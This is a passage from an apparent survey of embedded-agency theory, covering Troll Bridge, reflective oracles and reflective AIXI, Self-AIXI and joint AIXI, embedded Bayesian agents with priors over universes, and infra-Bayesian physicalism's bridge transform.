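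Garrabrant's second obstacle is that the agent has no prior to return to. Suppose the agent knows a random bit that a powerful predictor does not. When the bit is 1, the agent receives about 100 extra if the predictor expects it to take the five whenever the bit is 0. The best policy is to take the five on 0 and the ten on 1, which averages about 57.5. But an agent that sees a 0 gains nothing in that case from taking the five, so it takes the ten and loses the bonus when the bit is 1.

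The same thing happens when people try to keep secrets. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice holds a high or a low card and loses more money the more strongly Bob believes that it is high. She would like to show the card when it is low, but then Bob could infer that any card she didn't show was high. If she always shows low cards, she loses 50 cents a game on average, compared with 25 if she never does. A UDT agent finds the better policy by choosing it before seeing the card. To do this for mathematical facts, the agent would have to choose using the beliefs it held before it worked those facts out, and a logical inductor's early prices are not a prior it can use this way.

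### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat found a more troubling example, which Demski presents in *Troll Bridge*. It grew out of *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, a reply to Garrabrant's suggestion that proof lengths might separate real counterfactual consequences from spurious ones. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which in the simplest version means crossing when arithmetic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and being blown up is worth −10.

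The agent takes whichever action has the highest payoff it can prove, and stays put if there is a tie. Reasoning inside arithmetic, the derivation goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent crosses, and suppose also that there is a proof of "crossing leads to −10".
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing leads to something better, such as 10.
3. Arithmetic then gives two different payoffs for an action the agent really takes, so it is inconsistent.
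4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.

The agent finds this proof and does not cross. One could defend its caution, since it cannot prove that arithmetic is consistent. A commenter on the post makes the argument sound sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing was a good idea, which means that I am inconsistent, so I had better not. Demski replies by comparing this to chess, where a player must work out what a move leads to before calling it insane. If he starts from "only a madman would play this", he may reject the move merely because he always rejects it.

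The refusal is harder to defend when the agent uses probabilities. Suppose the agent maximizes expected utility and has a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it ever gives crossing a probability of zero. The troll blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of that rule. The same proof still works, so the agent becomes certain that crossing would end badly. It refuses even if it would lose only 0.000001 utility in an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing, however unlikely it thinks the bad case is. According to Demski, who omits the proof, a logical inductor with forced exploration may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, then find the argument and never cross again.

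So the chicken rule, which prevents the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, leads to a different kind here. Dropping the rule would bring back the first kind, which Demski considers much more common. He leaves open the possibility that the problem is too hard, and that agents that reason about themselves will always be vulnerable to it.

### Is conditional probability enough?

The opposing view is that an agent needs no special counterfactuals, because it can ask what is probable given that it takes an action. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021) supports this view with a Dutch book argument that a bookmaker can take money from any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones.

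Suppose, for example, that a causal agent in the twins' game is still undecided and gives its twin an even chance of defecting. A bookmaker offers a ticket that pays a dollar if the twin defects and is void unless the agent defects too. Conditional on its own defection, the agent is sure that its twin will defect, so it pays 95 cents for the ticket. At the moment of choice, it evaluates defecting causally, so it values the ticket at only 50 cents and sells it back for 55. It then defects and loses 40 cents whatever its twin does.

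The argument persuaded Eisenstat, who had preferred a more permissive theory in which counterfactuals are subjective in much the same way as probabilities. The main constraint in that theory is that a claim about what an action would lead to must come true if the agent takes the action.

The best reply is Troll Bridge, where an agent that relies on conditional probability refuses a nearly certain gain for a circular reason. Another limit is that, in Garrabrant's market, bets conditional on an action the agent never takes are always void, so no bookmaker can exploit absurd beliefs about that action. The Dutch book argument is therefore weakest for the actions that cause trouble in the five-and-ten problem.

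Demski accepts both the argument and the reply, and looks for a theory between them. He wants counterfactual expectations to match conditional ones in the real world, but not necessarily inside every hypothetical. Suppose an agent expects 10 from crossing, and would still expect 10 even if it found a proof that crossing was bad. Within the troll argument, it could then cross for an ordinary reason, so step 3 no longer follows. Löb's theorem therefore can't be applied, and the agent never proves that crossing is bad. The conditional expectation also stays at 10, so there is no gap between the two expectations for the bookmaker to exploit.

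This shows that an agent could avoid both problems, but the match between its two expectations is built in. Demski would like the match to result from learning, at least where the agent gets good feedback, but he acknowledged in 2021 that he did not yet have a theory in which it does.

### Known source code and the general case

The successes so far all depend on designers having specified in advance which program is the agent. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure finds the best provable outcome if someone supplies the code of the agent and its world. It needs no separate method for locating copies of the agent, because the proofs locate them. FairBot and PrudentBot receive their opponents' code as input.

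Even with the code, the procedure can go wrong when it evaluates a program other than itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in a world where "High" yields a payoff of 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. One can prove in arithmetic that the program never returns "Medium", and therefore also that if it returns "Medium", the payoff is 3, so the procedure may recommend "Medium". It is unclear what the right answer would be based on, or whether a program this simple has any choices; Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

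Applying FDT's formula to a world made of molecules raises the same difficulty. Someone has to find the physical processes that compute the agent's decision function, including any in another programming language or in deliberately scrambled code. The model should also include looser connections. For example, if an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the opponent's action should depend partly on the agent's function and partly on chance. Nobody has a general rule for drawing such a model, or for deciding which mathematical facts to keep fixed when supposing that the function returns something other than its actual output.

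Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the right answers look obvious to us because we see these problems from outside. When we describe the five-and-ten problem and then try different agents in it, we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world, which is most of the difficulty. They also consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and that agents simply invent them. People still manage to take the ten. Someone who knows they will take it may have an absurd idea of the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the five", but they still expect the five to be worth less. The formal agents can have equally absurd ideas about taking the ten, and nothing in their reasoning corrects them.

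## Universal priors that include the agent

Some researchers think Solomonoff's framework is basically sound but its set of hypotheses is too small. If AIXI goes wrong among agents like itself because that set includes no world containing them, one can try adding such worlds. This approach keeps Bayesian updating, dominance and the error bounds. Its main obstacle is that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its current set.

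### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

A program can approximate the probabilities in AIXI's hypotheses from below. AIXI's choice of action is harder to compute because it depends on which of two expected rewards is larger. Suppose the current estimates are 0.61 for one action and 0.58 for the other. Further computation can change either estimate, so the ranking can reverse at any time. If the true values are equal, there may be no finite calculation that shows this.

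A quantity is limit-computable, a weaker standard than being computable, if some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right value, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. For example, whether a program halts is limit-computable, because one can run it, guess "no" for as long as it runs, and switch to "yes" if it stops. AIXI is not even limit-computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that a version that only has to choose nearly optimal actions is limit-computable, but that version is still too hard to compute to be one of the hypotheses.

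Adding the agent to the set by hand doesn't work either. Suppose two agents each have a list of strategies that the other might follow, and the first agent's best strategy is missing from the second agent's list. If the second agent adds it, its beliefs change, and its own best strategy may change too. The first agent might then have to add that new strategy to its list, and so on. The lists have to start out containing the best strategies for agents whose beliefs are based on those lists.

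Such lists would be valuable because of a result that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. Bayesian players of an endlessly repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, provided that each player's prior has a grain of truth about the others. For two decades, the known examples were tiny. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes one for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy on the list cooperates until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also on the list. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property.

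### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle takes a program $T$, an input $x$ and a fraction $p$, and answers the question "does $T$ output 1 on $x$ with probability greater than $p$?" The program may consult the same oracle while it runs. Let $\lambda(1)$ and $\lambda(0)$ be the probabilities that $T$ outputs 1 and 0, and let $O$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. For every query, the oracle must satisfy

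$$\lambda(1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda(0) > 1 - p \;\Rightarrow\; O = 0$$

When neither condition applies, the oracle can give either answer or choose at random. This happens if $T$ outputs 1 with probability exactly $p$. It can also happen if $T$ sometimes runs forever, so that $\lambda(1)$ and $\lambda(0)$ add up to less than one.

The obvious threat is a program that queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. Let $T$ query whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability above one half, then output 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. If the oracle returns yes with probability $q$, then $T$ outputs 0 with probability $q$ and 1 with probability $1 - q$.

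- If $q$ is less than 1/2, $T$ outputs 1 more than half the time, so the first condition requires $q = 1$.
- If $q$ is more than 1/2, $T$ outputs 0 more than half the time, so the second condition requires $q = 0$.

Both cases lead to contradictions, so $q = 1/2$. The program then outputs 0 and 1 equally often, neither condition applies, and the oracle may toss a fair coin. Every reflective oracle must do so for this program. A logical inductor handles sentences about its own prices similarly, by settling on a price at the threshold.

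Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can meet the conditions for all programs at once, but their proof did not give a way to find one. Leike and colleagues give a procedure that lists all possible queries and, at stage $k$, tries answers to the first $k$, using only probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs in those queries for $k$ steps to check whether any answer already breaks a condition. If none does, it refines the answers and moves on to the next query. If no refinement works, it backtracks. Each stage has finitely many options, so the procedure returns to any given stage only finitely often, and the answers converge to a reflective oracle, which is therefore limit-computable.

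Reflective oracles cannot solve the halting problem. If they could, a program could compute in advance what a limit-computable reflective oracle would answer about it, then deterministically do the opposite. The oracle's freedom to randomize some answers removes just enough information to prevent this.

### Reflective AIXI and the grain-of-truth theorem

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used these oracles in 2015 to define reflective AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the environments that probabilistic programs can generate with access to one fixed oracle. These can include programs that might run forever, because the oracle assigns the missing probability. The probability of a 1 is the value at which the oracle's answer changes from yes to no as $p$ increases.

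Every hypothesis of reflective AIXI therefore guarantees a next percept, which eliminates the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as a chance of death. Reflective AIXI can still consider environments in which the reward falls to zero and stays there, but it weights them as it would any other pattern.

Leike and colleagues prove first that the weighted average of all these environments is itself one of them, and dominates the rest. They then show that an agent with the oracle can act optimally. Since each hypothesis now has probabilities that add up to one, the agent can approximate the value of an action from above as well as from below. To choose between actions $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

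$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is more than one half. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.8 and $\beta$ 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle must answer yes and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal. The agent never has to find out that there was a tie.

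The grain-of-truth theorem follows. For any prior over these environments that a program can approximate from below, the Bayes-optimal policy is computable with the same oracle. Each agent's hypotheses therefore include a computable world that contains several such agents, all equally powerful. With a limit-computable oracle, the agents are limit-computable too. Surprisingly, enlarging AIXI's set of hypotheses makes the ideal agent easier to compute. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents, partly because it suggests a way to approximate AIXI.

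A grain of truth guarantees that an agent will predict well what follows from its own actions, but the agent may still act badly. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian players who do not know that this is the game. The first always plays heads, heads, tails in a loop, and the second always plays heads. The second could win every round by responding to the loop. But each player's prior assigns a very high probability to never receiving reward again if it departs from its routine, so neither tries anything else and discovers that this is false. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains the proofs for worlds with several agents.

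Their remedy is Thompson sampling. The agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. This makes it explore enough to learn. In any computable world, if every agent does this, the probability that each one's policy is nearly a best response tends to one, even if the agents did not initially know that the others existed.

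The standard behind this result is weak in dangerous worlds because it compares the agent's prospects only with the best prospects available from its current situation. An agent that has already dropped an anvil on its head, and can earn no reward whatever it does, meets the standard perfectly. The theorem therefore settles whether reflective AIXI can represent agents like itself, but does little to solve Bensinger's anvil problem.

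### Repairs, and the question of whose oracle

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor return to the 2016 theorem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They concede that the earlier paper neither fully stated nor proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game but not each other's strategies. They construct a suitable set of strategies and prove that Bayesian players who know the game, and whose priors cover this set, eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, very impatient players therefore end up choosing heads or tails at random with roughly equal probability, although Bayesian decision theory does not require players to randomize.

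Economists had published several proofs that this was impossible. John Nachbar's proof assumes, among other things, that for every randomizing strategy on the list, the list also contains a deterministic strategy whose moves the randomizing one always makes with at least some fixed probability. The reflective set breaks this assumption because it includes a strategy that, at step $t$, queries the oracle about the $t$-th program's move and plays the opposite. Every deterministic strategy on the list therefore makes a move at some step that this strategy never makes at that step. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's proof adds a small random real number to the payoffs, which almost always destroys the exact ties that make players willing to randomize. The reflective set has only countably many members, so it cannot accommodate arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs.

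The theorems assume that every player uses the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say this is hard to justify, and tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more reasonable when the agent uses the oracle only to predict itself and its environment. The actual environment then does not have to use an oracle, as long as it is one of the agent's hypotheses.

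Solomonoff's prior already depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine, and a reflective prior also depends on an arbitrary choice of oracle. The conditions do not fully determine how an oracle assigns the missing probability, and any probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. The distributions that an ordinary computer can estimate to any chosen precision are available with every reflective oracle. The choice therefore matters only outside that range, but the agents themselves are outside it.

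### Self-AIXI

Reflective AIXI can represent other agents like itself, but it plans as though its own future choices were entirely up to it. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent in 2023 that is uncertain about its own policy. Their Self-AIXI has a prior over environments, with weighted average $\xi$, and a separate prior over policies that it might be following, with weighted average $\zeta$. After a history $h$, it chooses

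$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_{a}\; V_\xi^{\zeta}(h, a)$$

where $V_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the reward that the agent expects if it takes $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. It does not search through future plans. Each choice improves slightly on what the agent expected of itself, and its record of past choices teaches $\zeta$ to expect further improvements. A chess player who assumes that she will find good moves later on, without working them out, is doing something similar.

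Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. They assumed that Self-AIXI's actual policy is among those it considers, but did not construct a set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues construct one using reflective oracles, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports a similar solution. The argument still requires a second condition, on how the agent would behave after histories that its own policy never produces. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition slightly unnatural and say that nobody has shown it to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

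*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids such assumptions by making the agent take a random action with a small fixed probability at each step. The agent's behaviour then becomes nearly optimal in the long run, but the random actions carry the usual danger of forced exploration.

### One prior over actions and percepts

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. A more direct way to put the agent inside its prior is to write its actions and percepts as one string, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, and apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole string. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It predicts the next percept from the conditional probability $M(e_t \mid a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t)$ and uses these predictions to plan. Wyeth and Hutter found that researchers usually assumed this approach would fail but had not proved it.

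In AIXI, actions are inputs to the hypotheses, so taking an action never changes a hypothesis's weight. In joint AIXI, every hypothesis also predicts the agent's actions and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts them. The agent's choices are therefore evidence about its world, so joint AIXI uses a form of evidential decision theory.

This can prevent joint AIXI from learning even a very simple environment, in which each action and each percept is a single bit and the percept always equals the action just taken. AIXI learns this at once, because "copy the action" is a short program that fits every history. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem to show that, for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will match the action, and the total probability it gives to the correct percepts tends to zero.

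The usual guarantee fails because "copy the action" is only half a hypothesis about the joint string. A complete one has to generate the actions too, for example by tossing a coin for each. That hypothesis gives any $t$ rounds of copying a probability of $2^{-t}$, so by dominance $M$ gives them at least $c \cdot 2^{-t}$. But this is a bound on actions and percepts together. Suppose $M$ gives each action a 60% chance, somewhat better than a coin. After 100 rounds, the bound guarantees only that the percepts received a total probability of

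$$c \cdot (0.5/0.6)^{100} \approx c/80{,}000{,}000$$

whereas AIXI's prior would give them at least some fixed constant forever. Predicting the actions well can thus use up the guarantee that was supposed to cover the percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter consider a partial fix, which is to rescale Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to one. The predictor then learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops producing percepts, whatever the agent does. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

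Together, the two results identify the mistake in the copying world. After rescaling, the wrong percept's share of the probability tends to zero. So whenever the original predictor still gives the correct percept a probability well below one late in the sequence, nearly all the rest must be missing probability, which represents the chance that the string ends rather than the chance of a mismatch. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI would repeatedly predict that it might die, even though the world only copies.

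None of this proves that joint AIXI behaves badly. An adversary chooses the troublesome, uncomputable action sequence to defeat the predictor, whereas joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. However, its behaviour is also too hard to compute to be among its hypotheses, so the standard theorems do not show that it learns from its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as adversarial because they have no useful guarantee about them, and they leave open whether the agent does well in reasonable environments.

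### Priors over universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, also uses a single prior for actions and percepts, but chooses the hypotheses so that the agent is one of them. Each hypothesis is a "universe" $\lambda$, a probability distribution over whole histories of the agent's actions and percepts. The agent's prediction for its next percept is

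$$\rho(e_t \mid h, a_t) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h, a_t)\,\lambda(e_t \mid h, a_t)$$

where the weight $w$ of each universe depends on the action $a_t$ as well as on the earlier history $h$. The same weighted average also predicts the agent's actions, and so serves as its model of itself.

The twin Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if only one defects), shows what such a prior can do. Suppose an agent divides its belief among four universes as follows:

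| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Agent defects | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If it cooperates, it becomes 90% sure that its twin cooperates too, and expects $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. If it defects, it expects $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$, so it cooperates. An agent that treated itself and its twin as independent, with the same even odds for each, would put probability 0.25 in every cell. It would expect 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so it would defect. An agent in this game prefers to cooperate only if it assigns probability above 3/4 to its twin matching its move.

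The paper measures how far a prior links an agent's policy $\pi$ to its environment $\nu$ by

$$S = \log \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

which is zero when they are independent. In the table, $S$ is about 0.85 bits for the universe in which both cooperate. Averaged over all four universes, it is about 0.53 bits. A linked prior also helps with prediction. If one averages over universes according to the linked prior, its total error is never greater than that of the independent version.

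According to the paper, a simplicity prior creates such links automatically, because a universe where two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one where they run different programs. The paper proves that the average link is always positive under a Solomonoff prior.

An agent with only its prior to go on would defect against a stranger. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits and "the other player runs the same program" takes 20. An exact copy is then far more probable than any particular unrelated program of 1,000 bits, but its probability is still only about $2^{-20}$, or one in a million, and the many other possible programs can together have nearly all the weight. The prior helps once the agent has evidence. About 20 bits of it can make the copy a serious possibility, whereas an agent that treats its opponent as unrelated may need up to 1,000 bits to learn the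 same program from scratch. In the thought experiment, the agent has conclusive proof that it faces a copy, so it does not need to rely on the prior.

All this assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the prior over universes dominates the actual universe, which includes the agent. The prior's predictions of both percepts and actions then converge to the true probabilities as the history unfolds. The paper obtains such priors by extending the reflective-oracle construction. It also proves that an alternative exists, the "reflective universal inductor", a universal predictor that the programs among its hypotheses can use to make their own predictions. Agents with these priors can predict one another without an endless regress of "he thinks that I think". The Google researchers also regard them as an idealized model of AI agents built on foundation models, which likewise predict sequences of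 actions and observations.

The paper mentions in a remark that an agent's prior affects its policy, which is part of the universe, so changing the prior changes the universe it is supposed to describe. This may be the paper's most important consequence for the problem of priors. In Solomonoff's setting, two forecasters with different priors can compete on the same data, but two embedded agents with different priors will generally live through different histories, so a better score might mean only that one agent has made its own history more predictable. Soares's worry about predictors that rearrange their surroundings applies here too.

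### Embedded equilibria

Nash equilibrium assumes that the other players' strategies stay the same when one player changes strategy. Agents that see their own choices as evidence about other agents don't make this assumption, so the paper defines new kinds of equilibrium for them. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent follows the policy that is best according to its own beliefs about the universe, including what it thinks its actions reveal about others. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share an accurate account of how their policies are related. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

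The paper proves that, given a grain of truth, embedded Bayesian agents in repeated games converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. They reach objective embedded equilibria only under further conditions. If the agents do not know the rules of the game or cannot see each other's moves, they reach only a weaker form of subjective embedded equilibrium, which allows correlations between the agents.

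"Subjective" is a substantial qualification. The convergence theorem covers the actions that agents take, and agents may never test their beliefs about other actions. The framework requires the prior to give every history some positive probability, which prevents the 0/0 problem but doesn't make the resulting expectations sensible. An agent might take the five-dollar bill every day and believe that taking the ten would reveal a universe in which it gets nothing. That agent would correctly predict everything that ever happens to it, and it can be in subjective embedded equilibrium.

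Evidential reasoning also has known problems. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who profits from agents who pay because paying is evidence of a good outcome, and a prior over universes does not prevent this. The Google researchers chose evidential reasoning because it allows similar agents to cooperate and because current predictive models estimate conditional probabilities. They did not use functional decision theory because they considered it hard to formalize for sequences of decisions.

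### Whether self-prediction puts the agent in a world

The agents in this section differ in what their priors cover and in what they learn from their own actions:

| Agent | What the prior covers | What its own actions are evidence about | Is its behaviour among its hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Environments | Nothing | No |
| Reflective AIXI | Environments with access to an oracle | Nothing | Yes, as part of an environment |
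| Self-AIXI | Environments and, separately, its own policy | Its policy | Yes, with a reflective oracle |
| Joint AIXI | Strings of actions and percepts | Its policy and its environment | No |
| Embedded Bayesian agent | Universes | Its policy and its environment | Yes, with a suitable prior |

The constructions that succeed all need unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter call this the main and serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and add that it is unclear how such an agent would treat the prospect of improving its own reasoning. An agent that already computes everything gains nothing from a faster chip, so the theory barely addresses one of Bensinger's original complaints. A program can approximate a limit-computable agent, but it doesn't indicate when its answers have settled, and its early answers may be worthless.

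Reflective oracles get around Soares's argument from size by giving every program in the world the same power as the agent. The grain-of-truth theorem therefore applies to a world in which oracles exist. A physical agent would have to use an approximation, and there is no proof that the approximation's hypotheses include a world that contains it.

Self-prediction partly handles damage to the agent, which AIXI's hypotheses leave out. A prior over universes includes some in which the agent's actions become random after an anvil falls. An agent that plans one step ahead and uses its self-model to predict its later actions can take this into account, because it will expect to act badly after the accident and earn little reward. An agent that plans an entire optimal policy cannot, because it ignores its self-model and assumes it will carry out its plan. Even for the one-step agent, the theorems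 about behaviour assume that every real action comes from the agent's decision rule. The agent can consider the possibility of an accident that overwrites its policy, but the theorems don't cover cases where one happens.

The result for the Heating Up game is similarly mixed. AIXI's environments cannot represent the game because they receive only actions. A universe also generates the actions and can make the reward depend on how they were produced, so the prior can represent the game. But the agent chooses only its next action. It cannot control how much it thinks before choosing, which in the ideal case is an infinite amount.

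A universe describes a single string of one agent's strictly alternating actions and percepts. The program that produces the string may simulate a whole physical world, but it must also contain a rule for extracting this agent's string from that world. The agent has no separate belief about this rule that it could examine or revise. Even if the world contains two copies of the agent, or switches it off for an hour, the formalism still assumes that there is one uninterrupted string and that its owner is already specified.

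## Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel propose a formal theory of naturalized induction. The agent's hypotheses describe the world from nobody's point of view, and the agent locates itself in that world by checking where its own source code is running. The same construction also provides the agent's counterfactuals.

### The towel on the camera

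Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera and every pixel goes black. A Cartesian agent has to take seriously the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) changes. This hypothesis is only a few bits longer than ordinary physics, because "all pixels black" is a short description of an observation. Singling out that camera in terms of particles and fields would take an enormous description, and a physicist would dismiss the idea at once. Kosoy and Appel conclude that a Cartesian simplicity prior gives the observer a special status that it does not have in science. Such an agent also cannot favour a theory, such as evolution, for explaining the agent's existence, because the agent takes its existence for granted.

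Kosoy and Appel also object that a Cartesian hypothesis needs long rules for translating physics into observations. Solomonoff's predictor makes only a limited total error, however long those rules are, but they answer that an agent that learns by acting can make far more than one error per bit of the rules. If it has to guess an $n$-bit password, for example, each wrong guess rules out only one possibility, so it needs on the order of $2^n$ tries, and ten more bits multiply that number by about a thousand. This is a good answer for agents, but the guarantee still holds for pure forecasters.

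### Sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism is an earlier theory by Kosoy and Appel about how to learn when the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. In episode 14 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy discussed a sequence whose even-numbered bits follow a pattern that the agent might learn, while its odd-numbered bits are a mystery.

Suppose the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are always 1. A Bayesian starts with equal confidence in two hypotheses. In the first, the even bits are always 0 and the odd bits are fair coin tosses. In the second, each even bit has a 60% chance of being 0 and the odd bits are always 1. Each pair of bits has probability 0.5 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second, so the odds shift towards the second by a factor of 1.2 per pair. After 26 pairs, the Bayesian favours the second by more than 100 to 1. It now gives the next even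 bit only about a 60% chance of being 0, although the first hypothesis predicts every even bit correctly.

An infra-Bayesian agent can believe that the even bits are 0 without guessing about the odd ones. Its hypothesis is the set $C$ of all probability distributions in which the even bits are 0, and it has no opinion about which member of the set is correct. This lack of opinion is known as Knightian uncertainty. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the best worst case:

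$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in C}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U]$$

where $U$ is its utility. If the true distribution is anywhere in $C$, the agent's expected utility is at least as high as this worst case. A set that leaves too much open guarantees very little, but the agent no longer needs a hypothesis that is correct in every detail. Kosoy thinks this suits an embedded agent, which is smaller than its world. The theory also handles problems in which a predictor has already worked out what the agent will do, and Kosoy says that its verdicts there are more or less those of functional decision theory.

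### Programs and physics in one hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel fix a finite list of programs and write $\Gamma$ for the set of all conceivable combinations of their outputs. Only one combination is mathematically correct, but the agent may not know which. A program that never halts can be given any output, because no observation could contradict it. They write $\Phi$ for the set of possible states, or whole histories, of the physical world. Each hypothesis can have its own $\Phi$, so one might describe atoms and another quantum fields.

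A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of probability distributions over pairs $(y, x)$, where $y$ is a combination of outputs and $x$ is a physical state. The probabilities in each distribution may add up to less than one. For example, someone waiting for a computer to finish a long calculation has a joint belief about the answer and the number that will appear on the screen. They know neither, but they can be sure that the two will match.

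The bridge transform uses $\Theta$ to derive which programs the universe is running. Intuitively, a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program given a different output. To make this precise, Kosoy and Appel add a set $\alpha$ of the combinations of outputs that the physical facts leave open. A program is running if it has the same output in every combination in $\alpha$.

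A distribution $\theta$ over triples $(y, \alpha, x)$ belongs to the transformed hypothesis $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ if it passes two tests. The actual combination $y$ must always be in $\alpha$, and for every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$,

$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma \times \Phi}\;\chi_{y \in \alpha}\,(s \times \mathrm{id})_*\,\theta \;\in\; \Theta$$

The second test replaces each $y$ with $s(y)$, discards the cases where the new combination is not in $\alpha$, and then drops $\alpha$. The result must still belong to the original hypothesis $\Theta$. If physics leaves several outputs open, swapping one for another should never produce a belief that $\Theta$ excludes.

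### Two programs and one bit of physics

Suppose two programs, A and B, each output one bit. Their combined output is 00, 01, 10 or 11, with A's bit written first. The physical world is a single bit that always equals A's output. The agent knows this but knows nothing about what the programs output, so $\Theta$ contains every distribution over the pairs (00, 0), (01, 0), (10, 1) and (11, 1).

Suppose both programs in fact output 0, so the physical bit is 0. Here are four of the possible sets $\alpha$:

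| Outputs left open | Meaning | Result of the swap test |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 01 | A is running, B is not | Passes, since (01, 0) is allowed |
| 00 | Both are running | Passes, since there is nothing to swap |
| 00, 10 | B is running, A is not | Fails, since (10, 0) is not allowed |
| 00, 01, 10, 11 | Neither is running | Fails for the same reason |

Every set that passes fixes A's output, so A is definitely running. B might be running or might not.

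Now suppose the agent already knows that both outputs are 0. Its hypothesis then allows only the pair (00, 0). The set containing 00 and 01 fails the test, because the swap produces (01, 0), which the agent has ruled out. Only the set containing 00 alone passes. B now counts as running even though nothing in the physical world depends on it, because the test relies on outputs that could change without affecting physics, and the agent has already ruled out any change in the outputs.

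Replacing this knowledge with ordinary probabilities doesn't help. Suppose the agent's hypothesis is one distribution in which A outputs 0 and B's output is a fair coin toss unconnected to physics. If B were not running, we could swap all its 1s for 0s, but the output 0 would then have probability 1 instead of 1/2, which the hypothesis excludes. So whenever the probabilities add up to one, B has to be running. In the discussion of the post, Kosoy says the theory needs infra-Bayesianism because, with Bayesian hypotheses, more or less every program is always running. A set of distributions avoids the problem if it contains both "B certainly outputs 0" and "B certainly outputs 1", because a swap then turns one member of the set into another.

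The connection between a program and physics can also be partial. Suppose a lamp lights up with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.7, so the transform allows a probability of at most 0.3 that the program is not running. Kosoy and Appel prove that, in general, this maximum is one minus the total variation distance, which is the size of the distributions' overlap.

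The agent has to apply the transform to each hypothesis separately, before weighting them by the prior. Suppose that under one hypothesis a physical bit copies a program's output, and under another the bit is always the opposite of that output. The program is running under both hypotheses. But if the agent averaged them with equal weights before applying the transform, the bit would be equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the program's output, and the program might no longer count as running.

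### How the agent finds itself and chooses

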